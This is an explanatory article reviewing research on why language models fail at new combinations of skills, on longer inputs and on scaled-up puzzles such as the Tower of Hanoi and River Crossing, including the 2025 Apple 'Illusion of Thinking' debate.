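BERT had learned clues that usually went with the right answer, such as the number of rules in a problem. The more rules a problem contains, the more likely any given statement is to follow from them. Among rule-priority problems with 80 rules, the answer was "true" 92.7% of the time. When the researchers selected training data in which the number of rules barely predicted the answer, accuracy on label-priority problems at depth six rose from 57.3% to 68.1%.

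Test problems from the same source as the training problems contain the same clues, so a model can score well on them either by applying the rules or by learning what true and false problems tend to look like. Removing all the clues isn't practical, because balancing just three of them, for a single combination of their values, would require generating at least 55.6 times as many problems. Training BERT on a mixture of both kinds of problems didn't fix this. It scored 95.6% at depth six on the mixture, but 55.2% on a slightly altered version of the label-priority problems.

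### Harder than anything in training

Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, propose defining reasoning as the ability to maintain performance on problems whose simplest solution is more complex than the solution to any problem in the training data. To meet this definition, a model that had learned only short Roman numerals, such as IV and XX, would have to read LXXXIX correctly.

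This differs from SCAN's "jump" test, where the new combinations needn't be any more complex than the old ones. It also differs from a test of length, because a long row of identical letters is easy to process while a short logic puzzle can take many steps. Samiei and colleagues define complexity as the length of the shortest possible description of a solution (its Kolmogorov complexity). No program can calculate this in general, so they suggest practical substitutes such as the number of reasoning steps.

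The proposal usefully rules out success by remembering solutions of the same size. But outsiders rarely know what a commercial model trained on, so they can't easily tell which problems are more complex than all of its training data. The definition would also exclude BERT's failure at logic, because its training data included problems of every depth in the test.

### When should a new combination work?

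*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) tries to define exactly which problems pattern matching can solve. It describes a learner that treats two fragments as interchangeable if they have led to the same result in every context it has observed. The learner can solve a new problem if a series of such swaps turns it into a problem from training. The paper calls the set of problems that can be solved this way the coverage of the data. Pattern matching gives the learner no basis for solving problems outside that coverage.

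*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) shows how a test of new combinations can make a model look better than it is. The study trained small transformers on chains of simple operations on strings of letters, such as sorting the letters or picking out the most frequent one. Picking the most frequent letter and then sorting gives the same result as sorting first, because a single letter needs no sorting. If a test counts the second order as new, the model may therefore pass by using a function it has already learned.

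Models trained to give only the final answer scored about 80% when every test chain had an equivalent in training, but got almost everything wrong when none did. In another version, each operation replaced letters according to a random table, so no two chains were equivalent. The answer-only models then scored zero on new combinations, even of just two operations. Models trained to write out each intermediate result were almost perfect on the same problems, but they also did worse when operations appeared in positions or pairings that had been rare in training.

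The effect also appeared in a larger model, Llama 3 8B, which Pruthi and colleagues trained to predict the output of computer programs. The model improved substantially when the training set included other programs that did the same job as those in the test, and only slightly when it didn't. They couldn't control the structure of these programs as tightly as they had with the string operations, and they don't claim that equivalence was the only cause of the difference.

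For some combinations, success is provable. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, combine a base model *p*_b with specialised models *p*_1 to *p*_k by multiplying their probabilities for the next token:

p ∝ p_b · (p_1 / p_b) · … · (p_k / p_b)

Suppose the base model copies text, one specialist changes every A to B, and another changes every C to D. At an A, the second specialist agrees with the base model, so its ratio to the base model is 1 and the first specialist decides the outcome. The reverse happens at a C, so the combined model makes both changes correctly. The proof requires each skill to act on a separate part of the output. It concerns separate models joined by a formula, so it doesn't guarantee that skills inside a single model will combine as neatly.

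### Does reasoning training remove the failure?

Written reasoning can greatly improve a model's arithmetic. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 14.2% of multiplications right with minimal reasoning and 97.8% with maximal reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only from 20.6% to 42.2%. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that without written reasoning, most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications, but even newer frontier models cannot solve five-digit ones.

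Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers without prescribing how to reach them. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) found that this kind of training improved results on several tests of new combinations of skills. Models trained to copy example answers often fell back on familiar structures when they made mistakes.

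Reinforcement learning can help a model combine skills in new ways, but the gains are uneven. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, a model could handle more numbers than in training and expressions with new shapes. It learned evenly balanced expressions before deeply nested ones. It remained unreliable when most of the nesting was on the right, as in 2 × (3 + (4 × 5)), possibly because it must write the first number before the rest of the expression.

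*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports that knowing each skill separately wasn't enough. Models had to see some combinations of the skills during training before they could use them in deeper ones. They also had to see combinations to learn which intermediate result to reuse, and simple combinations helped with this more than complicated ones. Similarly, in SCAN, a few dozen examples of "jump" in combination were enough for models to handle most of the other commands that used it.

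### Does tool use remove it?

If models fail because a combination is unfamiliar, software may be able to break it into familiar pieces. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) tested this in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, using a harness, the software that controls what input a model receives and which tools it can use. Their harness keeps a long input outside the model. The model writes code that splits the input and sends the pieces to fresh copies of the model, so that each copy gets a short, ordinary request.

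They trained a Qwen3 model on short versions of six kinds of task and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. With the harness, performance on the long tasks closely followed performance on the short ones. Without it, the model did well in training but improved less on the long tasks. A simpler harness, which let the model run code but not call other copies of itself, worked when a short program could solve the task but worked poorly when every piece needed a judgement about meaning.

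Training on the short tasks helped much less on eight harder benchmarks that required dividing up the work differently. It raised the average score of a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, from 46.1 to 48.5. Training that model on artificial examples of a suitable division for each benchmark raised the average to 58.5.

The strongest evidence comes from chaining tasks together. The researchers took 87 tasks that the trained model solved 97.5% of the time individually and combined them in chains of four, with each answer unlocking the next task. If the tasks were independent, the model should have completed about 90% of the chains (97.5% to the power of four). It completed 55.2%, even with two attempts at each task. The 97.5% figure may be slightly too high because the researchers picked tasks that the model did well on, but the rate would have to be as low as 86% for independent failures to explain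 the result.

Chaining tasks doesn't always hurt performance. Wan and colleagues had found that models completed chains of web-service jobs more often than the success rates on the separate jobs predicted. In the four-task chains, much of the loss came from doing all the tasks in one growing record. When the model was trained to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself after each one, it completed 77.5% of the chains. Only suggesting this in the prompt lowered the completion rate to 47.2%.

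### Pattern matching or unreliable execution?

The most direct way to distinguish the explanations is to vary how familiar the combination of steps is while keeping their number and difficulty fixed. Less familiar combinations should lower accuracy if the model matches patterns, but not if it has a sound method and makes occasional slips. By this standard, BERT in the logic experiment and the answer-only transformers of Pruthi and colleagues were matching patterns. Both were small models with narrow training, so the result may not apply to today's systems.

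Repeated attempts can also help distinguish slips from a mistaken pattern. Slips should fall in different places each time, so some attempts should succeed, while a mistaken pattern should tend to produce the same wrong answer. In Liu and colleagues' base-7 additions, one model usually failed on its first attempt but solved almost every problem within 32 attempts. Guessing is very unlikely to produce that result, so the model probably had a usable method that it rarely carried out correctly.

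Wrong answers can also offer clues to how a model calculates. *Close enough?* (2026) examined multiplication mistakes in small models. In one set of simple problems, wrong tens digits were still correctly odd or even 94% of the time, compared with about 45% expected by chance. Whether the answer's tens digit is odd or even depends only on the last digit of each number being multiplied and on whether each number's tens digit is odd or even. A model could therefore use a shortcut to get this right without working out the digit, whereas random slips in the schoolbook method would often get it wrong. Google's Gemma didn't show the pattern, so models of similar size may multiply in different ways.

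For large reasoning models doing arithmetic, unreliable execution now looks like the better explanation. GPT-5 went from 14.2% to 97.8% when it wrote out its working, which would be very unlikely if it had no general method. Long jobs that mix different skills are different, as the chained tasks show, and the cause of failure is harder to establish because outsiders can't check which combinations were in a commercial model's training data. They can invent new operations, explain them in the prompt and test them in pairs, but they also need to test each operation alone, since the model may be bad at one of them.

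## Why do models fail on inputs longer than those they were trained on?

Length generalization means maintaining performance on inputs longer than any seen in training. A person who has learned column addition on 15-digit numbers can also add 20-digit numbers, because every column works the same way. Language models often can't do this. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which Nogueira and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters on 15-digit addition and found that they could not add 20-digit numbers.

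Longer sums change where the model has to look for the digits. They don't require it to combine skills in a new way, since each column needs the same operation as before. An accumulation of small errors is also a poor explanation for that failure. If a model with a constant error rate per digit got 99% of 15-digit sums right, it would still get 98.7% of 20-digit sums right.

### How position becomes a problem

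A transformer processes text through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, every token collects information from earlier tokens through attention. The layer scores each earlier token, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the tokens' information. If the scores depended only on content, the model would struggle to distinguish two 4s at different places in the text. Most designs therefore add a position encoding, which either marks each token's place in the text or adjusts the scores according to the distance between two tokens.

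*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) divides addition into finding the right pair of digits and adding them with any carry. Adding a pair has only 200 possible cases (100 pairs of digits, each with or without a carry), so a model can learn it from short sums, but the task of finding the right pair changes with the length of the numbers.

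Suppose each digit is one token and every number is written units digit first, so that the model can work out the carries in order. To write the next digit of the sum of two *n*-digit numbers, the model needs one digit *n* tokens before the last token and another 2*n* + 1 tokens before it. For 15-digit numbers, those distances are 15 and 31. For 20-digit numbers, they are 20 and 41, neither of which was ever the right distance when the model trained on numbers of up to 15 digits.

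A model's behavior at an unfamiliar distance between tokens depends on its position encoding. If each position has its own learned marker, the markers beyond the training length may still hold their random starting values. Developers can prevent this by placing short examples at random points in a longer window, so that every marker gets some training. Position 90 then has a trained marker, but the model has still never had to retrieve a digit from 41 tokens back. If the encoding depends on distance instead, training has tuned the attention scores only at the distances that mattered in the training examples, and the scores at other distances are whatever the formula produces.

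Zhou and colleagues saw this kind of mistake in models trained on ten-digit addition. When tested on 11 digits, the models often added the digits next to the ones they should have added. Writing each pair of matching digits side by side in the question didn't help, because the errors moved to neighbouring positions in the answer.

Attention also spreads more thinly as a text grows, a cause of failure that Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, list alongside position encoding. If the right token's score is *g* higher than the score of every other token, its weight among *n* tokens is

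weight = e^g / (e^g + n − 1)

If the right token's score leads every other score by 7, it gets 92% of the weight among 100 tokens, 52% among 1,000 and 10% among 10,000. One remedy multiplies every score by the natural logarithm of *n*, the number of tokens. For a lead of *g*, this turns e^*g* into *n*^*g*, so any lead above 1 keeps most of the weight on the right token, however long the text. Without the remedy, the weight shrinks gradually as the text grows, which explains slow declines better than it explains a failure between 15 and 20 digits.

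### Which tasks carry over to longer inputs

In early experiments, success on longer inputs varied with the task and with how the model set out its work. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil et al., 2022) showed that transformers failed on longer versions of certain reasoning tasks unless particular prompts had them write intermediate steps on a "scratchpad", according to the summary in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025).

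The following year, a group at Apple led by a different Zhou published *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023). They trained transformers from scratch on seven tasks and gave credit only for fully correct answers.

| Task | Longest training input | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another | 50 | Near perfect at 100 |
| Copying a list without repeats | 40 | Perfect at 50 |
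| Sorting numbers | 35 | Strong at 50 |
| Finding the most frequent item | 10 | Median accuracy of 50% at 60 |
| Copying a list made of two symbols | Various | Failed |
| Addition | Various | No better than chance with five extra tokens |
| Parity (is the number of 1s odd or even?) | Various | No better than chance with five extra tokens |

One explanation is that a transformer tends to extend a task to longer inputs if a short program, built only from operations that are easy for transformers, solves the task at every length. To copy a list without repeats, the model can find the previous appearance of the current symbol and output the symbol that followed it. This works as well for 1,000 symbols as for ten. But if the list contains only two different symbols, the current one has appeared many times before, and the model must count positions precisely to find the right appearance. Parity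 requires a running tally that is updated once per symbol, but the model's number of layers stays the same as the input gets longer.

The researchers present this as a rule for predicting results and don't claim that trained models contain such programs. Applying the rule depends on finding the short program, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. But the researchers used the rule to come up with changes that worked. They labelled digits of the same place value with the same letter, so that 42 + 39 = 81 became a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1, and the model could search for a letter instead of counting positions. With these labels and the units digit first, most models trained on more than about 40 digits got 50-digit sums right, even sums such as 381 + 619 in which every column produces a carry.

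With the digits in their usual order, the models failed on long carries until the researchers added many more examples of long carries to the training data. A scratchpad that kept a running tally also helped the models solve parity problems. A different scratchpad made it harder for them to find the most frequent item, so a scratchpad helps only if each written step is easier for the model than the original question.

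### Identical training scores, different limits

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined the letter labels and reversed digits with a more flexible position encoding. During training, they also gave tokens random position numbers, in increasing order but drawn from a larger range than the test needed, so that the model had already seen high position numbers. A 25-million-parameter model trained to add numbers of up to 40 digits then added 100-digit numbers correctly more than 98% of the time.

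That was the best of ten runs. All ten had almost no error on the training data and were perfect on new sums of up to 40 digits. On longer sums their results differed widely, and two runs with this encoding scored close to zero at 100 digits. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Changing the order of the data or stopping the training at a different point also changed the results.

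The length of sums that models could handle grew faster than the length they were trained on. Models trained on sums of up to 10 digits could not handle longer ones, but those trained on up to 20 digits reached 25, those trained on up to 30 reached 45, and those trained on up to 40 reached 100. Making the model bigger had no consistent effect. A model with 5 million parameters reached 80% accuracy on 100-digit sums, more than one with 268 million.

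### How long is long enough?

Theorists have since asked what training length would guarantee success at every length. Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that, for an idealised learner and a large class of tasks, some finite length is enough. Izzo and colleagues point out that the proof doesn't give the length. This matters because, as Chen, Ma and Li explain in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025), experimenters will see only failure if the required length is impractically large, even though the guarantee is true.

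Chen, Ma and Li calculated how long the training inputs need to be for finite automata, simple machines that read symbols one at a time and keep track of which of a fixed number of states they are in. If the right automaton has *c* states, a learner that always picks the simplest automaton consistent with the data must train on every input of up to 2*c* − 2 symbols. Parity needs two states, "odd so far" and "even so far", so inputs of one and two symbols are enough. Transformers have trouble with parity because they are a different kind of machine, and the two-state rule isn't simple for them.

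Izzo and colleagues gave the first such bounds for transformers, though only for idealised ones with one or two layers. Their proof uses simulation, in which a short input stands in for a long one by producing nearly the same result inside the model. If every long input has such a stand-in, a model that is right on all the short inputs must be nearly right on the long ones. Suppose a model must decide whether a text has more *a*s than *b*s. A text with 6,000 *a*s and 4,000 *b*s has the same proportions as one with six and four, so a model that works from proportions treats them alike. For 5,001 *a*s and 4,999 *b*s, no shorter text has exactly the same proportions, and an approximate stand-in may fall on the wrong side. The required training length therefore grows as the permitted error shrinks, and it also grows with the number of different tokens and the size of the model's weights.

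For deeper models, it may be impossible to calculate how long the training inputs need to be. Yang and colleagues studied C-RASP, a formal language for the counting and comparing that transformers can do. They proved that with two or more layers, no algorithm can calculate a training length that is always sufficient from the size of a task's description. The proof turns equations into C-RASP programs that accept some text only if the equation has a whole-number solution. If an algorithm could calculate how long a text to check, it would be possible to determine whether any such equation has a solution, which mathematicians have proved no general method can do.

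For transformers that round numbers to a fixed precision, as real computers do, there is a bound on how long the training examples need to be. The bound grows exponentially with the size of the task's description, and Yang and colleagues show that some tasks need examples that long. These are worst cases, so an everyday task may need much shorter ones.

### A few long examples or many short ones?

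Developers have a limited number of training tokens, which they can divide into many short examples or fewer long ones. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn worked out this tradeoff in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (October 2026). One of their test tasks is to decide whether a text contains every letter of a 15-letter alphabet. No text shorter than 15 letters can, so a model that always answers no fits such texts perfectly, however many it is trained on. Only about three in a million random texts of exactly 15 letters contain the whole alphabet, compared with 92% of random texts of 75 letters.

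In this theory, each task has a threshold length *C* below which success is not guaranteed. Just above it, training needs an enormous number of examples because so few of them show the relevant behaviour. With an alphabet of *s* symbols, lengthening the examples from *C* to *s* times *C* cuts the number needed by a factor of at least *s*^*C*/2. For two symbols and a threshold of ten, doubling the length to 20 cuts the number by a factor of at least 512. Beyond that point, extra length helps less, and adding more examples becomes the better option.

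Experiments by Henry and colleagues broadly agreed with their theory. They trained models on three families of tasks and tested them on texts five times as long as the training texts. When the training examples were longer, far fewer were needed. More complicated tasks needed longer examples and more of them, while model size had little effect. The researchers kept only runs that were perfect on the training data, which is harder to achieve on less tidy tasks. Their theory leaves out position encodings, and its constants are too large to give a realistic training length for any actual model.

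### When more training makes it worse

In another experiment from October 2026, Vasylenko and colleagues found that a model can lose its ability to handle longer inputs as training goes on. They trained transformers with 400 million parameters on texts of 2,000 tokens for about 80,000 steps, and tested them during training at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens on RULER, a benchmark of long-input tasks. In the simplest task, the model has to find a fact hidden in filler text.

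With weight decay, a standard technique that keeps pulling the model's weights towards zero, results peaked between 12,000 and 28,000 steps and then got worse. Without it, the RULER score peaked at 44,000 steps and was 55% higher, but by the end of training it had dropped to almost half its maximum. These curves show the best of several runs in each setting, so an unlucky start doesn't explain the decline. The researchers think the models become too closely fitted to the training length.

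Dropout, which blanks out random parts of the model's internal signals during training, reduced the damage. At 44,000 steps, the version with dropout beat the next best by 60%. The DeepMind group had found that heavy dropout severely harmed their addition models. Vasylenko and colleagues attribute this to dropout's usual placement, just before a step that rescales the signals, and got their gains by moving it to just after that step.

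Longer training had already caused the same problem in recurrent models, which compress everything they have read into a fixed-size state. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, argue that these models fail because training always starts from a blank state and so never covers the states that build up over a long text. The researchers continued training from the state left by another text, without using long texts. After 500 extra steps, about 0.1% of the original training, models trained on 2,000 tokens still predicted text well at lengths up to 128,000.

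### Borrowing length from a related task

Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, found that training on longer examples of a related task can also help a model handle longer inputs. They trained small transformers on addition with up to 16 digits and on two simpler tasks with up to 32 digits: adding each column without carrying, and marking where the carries occur. The models could then often add numbers of up to 32 digits, which they couldn't do after training on addition alone. Subtraction helped in the same way, and so did pairing two kinds of maze problem. Copying out the first number didn't help with addition, so exposure to longer inputs isn't enough by itself.

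The effect was strongest when the two training lengths differed by no more than a factor of two, and it varied between runs that differed only in their starting weights. Cai and colleagues also took versions of a small language model saved at different stages of its general training and trained each one on addition. The later versions did better on longer sums. This result need not contradict the finding that long training does harm, because the two experiments measured different things. The sums were short compared with the texts in the language model's earlier training, whereas Vasylenko and colleagues tested inputs longer than any their models had been trained on.

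Another approach is the looped transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly so that it can take more steps on longer problems. Liang, Jin and Pan (*Beyond the Training Horizon*, 2026) trained two kinds on chains of facts, where each step leads from one item to the next, using inputs of up to 12 tokens. Both worked beyond that length by reusing the procedure they had learned, but became unreliable on much longer chains. The internal signals that held the current item and marked progress along the chain deteriorated, and the models rarely corrected their errors.

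### Smooth loss curves and usable context windows

Developers track training mainly through the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Loss falls so regularly as models and datasets grow that researchers can forecast it with scaling laws. Yang and colleagues warn that these laws don't predict length generalization. In the 2021 addition experiment, making the models 60 times as large didn't get them from 15 digits to 20. The DeepMind addition models had nearly the same loss whether they succeeded or failed at 100 digits. An evaluator who sees only the loss, or scores at familiar lengths, can therefore see a model improve even though it still fails at the same length or an even shorter one.

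Vasylenko and colleagues' tests of SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, show that a model's score at the length it was trained on can be misleading. They took a version trained on texts of about 4,000 tokens and trained one copy a little further, at the same length, with their form of dropout.

| Version | Test | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Hidden fact | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
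| Original | All of RULER | 83.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| With dropout | Hidden fact | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| With dropout | All of RULER | 77.8 | 54.3 | 44.1 | 27.4 |

Anyone comparing the two versions only at 4K tokens would pick the original, which fails at 8K. The dropout version also restricts some layers to the most recent 4K tokens, but that change made almost no difference by itself.

The table also bears on context windows, the maximum input lengths that developers advertise. At 32K, the dropout version gets a perfect score on the hidden-fact test, but its overall RULER score has fallen by almost two thirds. Mamba2, a recurrent model trained on 2K tokens, shows the same gap. It found the hidden fact every time at 8K, while its RULER score fell from 38.3 to 8.5. DeepSeek-R1's high success rate at finding a hidden fact is likewise evidence about one of the easiest uses of a long window.

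Developers usually give a model a long context window by training it on short texts first and longer ones afterwards. This raises the length the model can handle, but its performance can still collapse suddenly beyond that length. The finished SmolLM3 base model was trained this way on texts of up to 64K tokens. Vasylenko and colleagues tested how well it learned from worked examples in the prompt, with longer prompts holding more examples. It scored 54.5 at 8K, 65.6 at 16K, 73.2 at 32K and 78.2 at 64K. At 128K it scored 4.6, whereas extending a smooth curve through the first four scores would give about 80.

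YaRN, which rescales the position encoding, raised the score at 128K to 83.3. It also lowered the score at 8K from 54.5 to 48.1, and the model scored only 57.4 at 512K. A buyer whose documents are mostly short could therefore lose accuracy by choosing the version with the longer window. For many commercial models, outsiders know the advertised window but not the lengths used in training, so they can't predict where a fall like the one after 64K might come. They have to test the model on their own kind of task at the lengths they intend to use, and test again when the developer releases a new version.

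## Did reasoning models really collapse on puzzles in 2025, and do they still?

Reasoning models did fail abruptly on puzzles in 2025, at puzzle sizes where the full answer would easily have fitted within their output limits. But some of the original evidence was faulty, and a model's failure to list hundreds of moves without a mistake is weaker evidence that it can't reason than many readers thought. Newer models get further on several of the puzzles. No published study appears to have repeated the original test on models from late 2026, so exactly how far the limits have moved is unknown.

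The original test comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025. They used puzzles because an experimenter can make a puzzle bigger without changing its rules, and because models may have seen the problems in standard maths benchmarks during training. Models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American maths competition, than on the 2024 edition, although people did better on the 2025 edition.

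### How the Apple test worked

The four puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi, the checkers puzzle, River Crossing, and Blocks World. In the checkers puzzle, red and blue checkers trade places along a line. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. The boat holds two people for two or three pairs, and three people for more pairs. In Blocks World, the model must interleave two equal stacks of blocks into one, moving only the top block of a stack each time.

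The researchers mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning one. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings and a smaller model derived from R1. They collected 25 attempts at each puzzle size and gave the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move failed the attempt, but solutions didn't have to be the shortest possible.

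On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on large ones. On easy puzzles, Claude's written reasoning often reached a correct solution early and then went on exploring wrong ones, while on harder puzzles the correct solution came late. With eight or more disks, its reasoning almost never contained a correct solution.

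| Puzzle | Where the models failed | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | From 7 or 8 disks | 127 or 255 |
| Checkers | Around 4 of each colour | 24 |
| River Crossing | Mostly from 3 pairs | 11 |
| Blocks World | Completely by 30 blocks | Roughly proportional to the number of blocks |

DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles and none with nine disks. In Blocks World, it solved 44.1% of puzzles with four blocks and none with 30. Neither percentage can come from exactly 25 attempts, so the number of attempts must have varied. The researchers did exclude answers in the wrong format.

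On the eight-disk puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first wrong move around move 40 or 50. If errors were equally likely on every move, it would have failed nearly four in ten five-disk puzzles, which need 31 moves, but it solved almost all of them. It also got past 100 moves on some ten-disk puzzles but failed before move 50 with twelve disks. Its error rate must therefore have depended on the puzzle's size as well as the number of moves.

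### Did the algorithm help?

In another experiment, the prompt included the standard algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, which solves each puzzle by solving the next smaller one twice. Accuracy didn't improve, and the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising because following a method should take much less work than discovering one. They concluded that the models had trouble carrying out logical steps.

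Critics replied that the models had probably already learned this textbook algorithm, so including it in the prompt added no information. The Apple researchers then repeated the experiment with the checkers puzzle, which they thought was less familiar, and again saw no real improvement. But the algorithm they supplied for checkers is a search that tries every possible move and backs up at dead ends. It doesn't specify the right moves, and following it can take far more steps than the solution itself. The checkers result is therefore poor evidence about whether models can follow instructions.

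The Hanoi result is better evidence, but it doesn't show a failure of reasoning. If models fail because they make occasional mistakes, having the algorithm shouldn't help much, since they still have to make the same number of moves. Raju and Netrapalli tested this explanation by keeping the puzzle at ten disks and asking for only the first few moves, then for progressively more. They numbered the disks in random order so that a memorised solution wouldn't work. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the decline fitted their formula for small random errors adding up.

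Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out one source of random error by setting DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose its most likely next token. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine. This shows that random choice of tokens wasn't the main cause, but a model's most likely token can also be wrong. The experiment also had effectively one trial per size, because Hanoi has one starting position for each number of disks and repeated attempts at zero temperature should be nearly identical.

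### Were the answers too long?

Lawsen (2025) credited Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing of *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, the best-known reply to the Apple paper. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Lawsen later said that the piece was a joke full of errors. Many people took it seriously, and several of its points are easy to check.

In the first version of the paper, Lawsen argued that the Hanoi answers didn't fit within the 64,000-token limit. The argument assumed that a model would rewrite the growing list of moves at every step, which would reach the limit at six or seven disks. Readers pointed out that models don't do this, and the revised version drops the assumption. At about ten tokens per move, a single list for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits. Lawsen now accepts that most models failed before nine disks, well short of the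 limit.

Output length could still have affected the largest puzzles. The Apple prompt told models to include the complete list of moves whenever they considered a solution in their reasoning. Two copies of a 12-disk list wouldn't fit within the output limit, though two of an eight-disk list take only about 5,000 tokens. The current version of the Apple paper leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks.

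### Did the models give up early?

Lawsen's revised argument is that the models chose to stop early. In an informal replication posted on Twitter, a model gave the start of a Hanoi solution and broke off "to avoid making this too long". A grader that sees only an incomplete list can't tell whether the model was unable to finish or chose to stop. Stopping early could explain some of the failures, but not an illegal move 40 moves into the list.

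Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that the length of the answer would not be a reason to stop. Each request started from the position the previous answer had reached. Success still dropped at around eight disks, which is strong evidence that long answers are not the whole explanation. However, there were only ten trials per size, and the method may have made the puzzle harder in another way. A model that starts from a half-finished position has to work out where it is in the plan, which it wouldn't need to do if it wrote the whole list by following the usual pattern from the beginning.

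Gemini performed worse when the work was split between two copies of it. They took turns proposing moves and began to struggle at only four disks. In most trials they made no illegal moves but went back and forth between the same positions without solving the puzzle.

### Why did the models reason less on harder puzzles?

In the Apple experiments, reasoning models reasoned at greater length as the puzzles grew, until the puzzles neared the size at which the models' accuracy collapsed. Then their reasoning got shorter, even though they had plenty of tokens left. This drop in length was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted it as a limit on how well reasoning scales with difficulty.

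At least some of the drop in reasoning tokens on Hanoi has a simpler explanation. Lawsen notes that on large puzzles, models tend to skip the intermediate positions and go straight to the final list of moves. The work then shifts from the reasoning to the answer, so the number of reasoning tokens falls even if the model writes just as much overall.

Token counts can also fall because an attempt ends early. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for a few moves at a time, an error in the first batch ended the trial and kept its total low. They therefore looked at the average number of tokens per request, which also rose with difficulty and then fell once the puzzle was too hard. They think the model had in some sense recognised that it couldn't solve the puzzle. The two Gemini models kept writing at length even when they were making no progress, so failure doesn't always come with shorter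 output.

Some newer models show the same pattern on very hard maths. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) sorted its problems into four levels and counted the tokens in failed attempts. From the easiest level to the hardest, the average fell from 101,700 to 73,900 for Claude Opus 4.6, from 79,100 to 54,800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and from 31,300 to 19,900 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models also switched strategies more often relative to how much they wrote, which suggests they abandoned each approach sooner. But across all attempts, successful or not, Kimi K2.6 wrote slightly more on the hardest problems than on the easiest, and GLM 5.1 showed no steady decline.

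### The River Crossing puzzles with no solution

Lawsen's most damaging objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. A boat for two can take at most three pairs across without breaking the rules, and a boat for three can take at most five. The Apple researchers used a three-person boat for puzzles with more than five pairs, so they marked models wrong for failing to solve puzzles that have no solution.

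The current version of Shojaee and colleagues' paper includes only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They say the main finding stands because most of the models were already failing at three pairs, where the puzzle can be solved in 11 crossings. That is a fair defence of the result for those models, but it doesn't make the result true of reasoning models in general, even in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the two-person boat, which Apple used for three pairs. It struggled with four and five pairs in a three-person boat, where it used the most tokens and succeeded least often.

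Gemini also reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four people. This is much less impressive than it sounds, because a boat for four can carry two complete pairs. The model can send two pairs over, bring one back, and repeat until all 100 pairs have crossed, which takes 197 trips. Each actor stays with their agent throughout. Shojaee and colleagues reasonably argue that puzzles with a boat this large aren't a good test of planning.

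### Four puzzles, four kinds of difficulty

The number of pairs, disks or moves can't be used to compare difficulty across different puzzles. The models in the Apple study solved more than half of the Hanoi puzzles that needed about 100 moves, yet failed River Crossing and checkers puzzles that needed only 10 or 20. The puzzles differ in how many choices the solver has and how much it must check before each move.

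| Puzzle | Choices at each move | What the solver must check |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | At most 3 legal moves | The top disks on two pegs |
| Checkers | At most 2 legal moves | The spaces next to the gap |
| Blocks World | At most 6 legal moves with three stacks | The top of the stack |
| River Crossing | 21 possible first boatloads with three pairs | Everyone in the boat and on both banks |

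A Hanoi solution is long but takes almost no search to find. The solver can move the smallest disk on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and there is only one legal move in between. In the checkers puzzle, pieces can't move backwards, so one wrong choice can lead to a dead end. In River Crossing, 12 of the 21 possible first boatloads for three pairs break the rules, and some of the violations happen on the bank the boat just left.

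Every small model that Mannem and colleagues trained on the puzzles scored zero on River Crossing, though the best one succeeded on Blocks World. The researchers attribute the failures to the need to check everyone's position at each step and to the number of possible boatloads, which reaches 175 with five pairs.

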